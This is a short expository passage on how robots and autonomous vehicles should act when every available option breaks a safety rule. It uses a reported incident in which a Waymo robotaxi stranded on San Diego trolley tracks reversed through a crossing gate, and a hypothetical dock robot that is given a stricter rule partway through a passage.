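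Sometimes every option breaks a rule. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* reports that on 17 November 2026 a car became stranded on the tracks with the crossing gates down and the warning lights flashing. The car reversed off the tracks through a gate arm, damaging the barrier. An avoid set that included both standing on the tracks and driving through a lowered barrier would have forbidden the car to stay or to leave that way. Breaking the barrier was the better choice because a train could have killed someone.

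An engineer can prevent some of these situations by deciding in advance where the robot may wait. The dock robot, for example, should ask about the passage before it enters. If it receives a new, stricter rule halfway through, it should normally drive on to the far end, keeping as far from the edge as it can, because stopping would prolong any violation.
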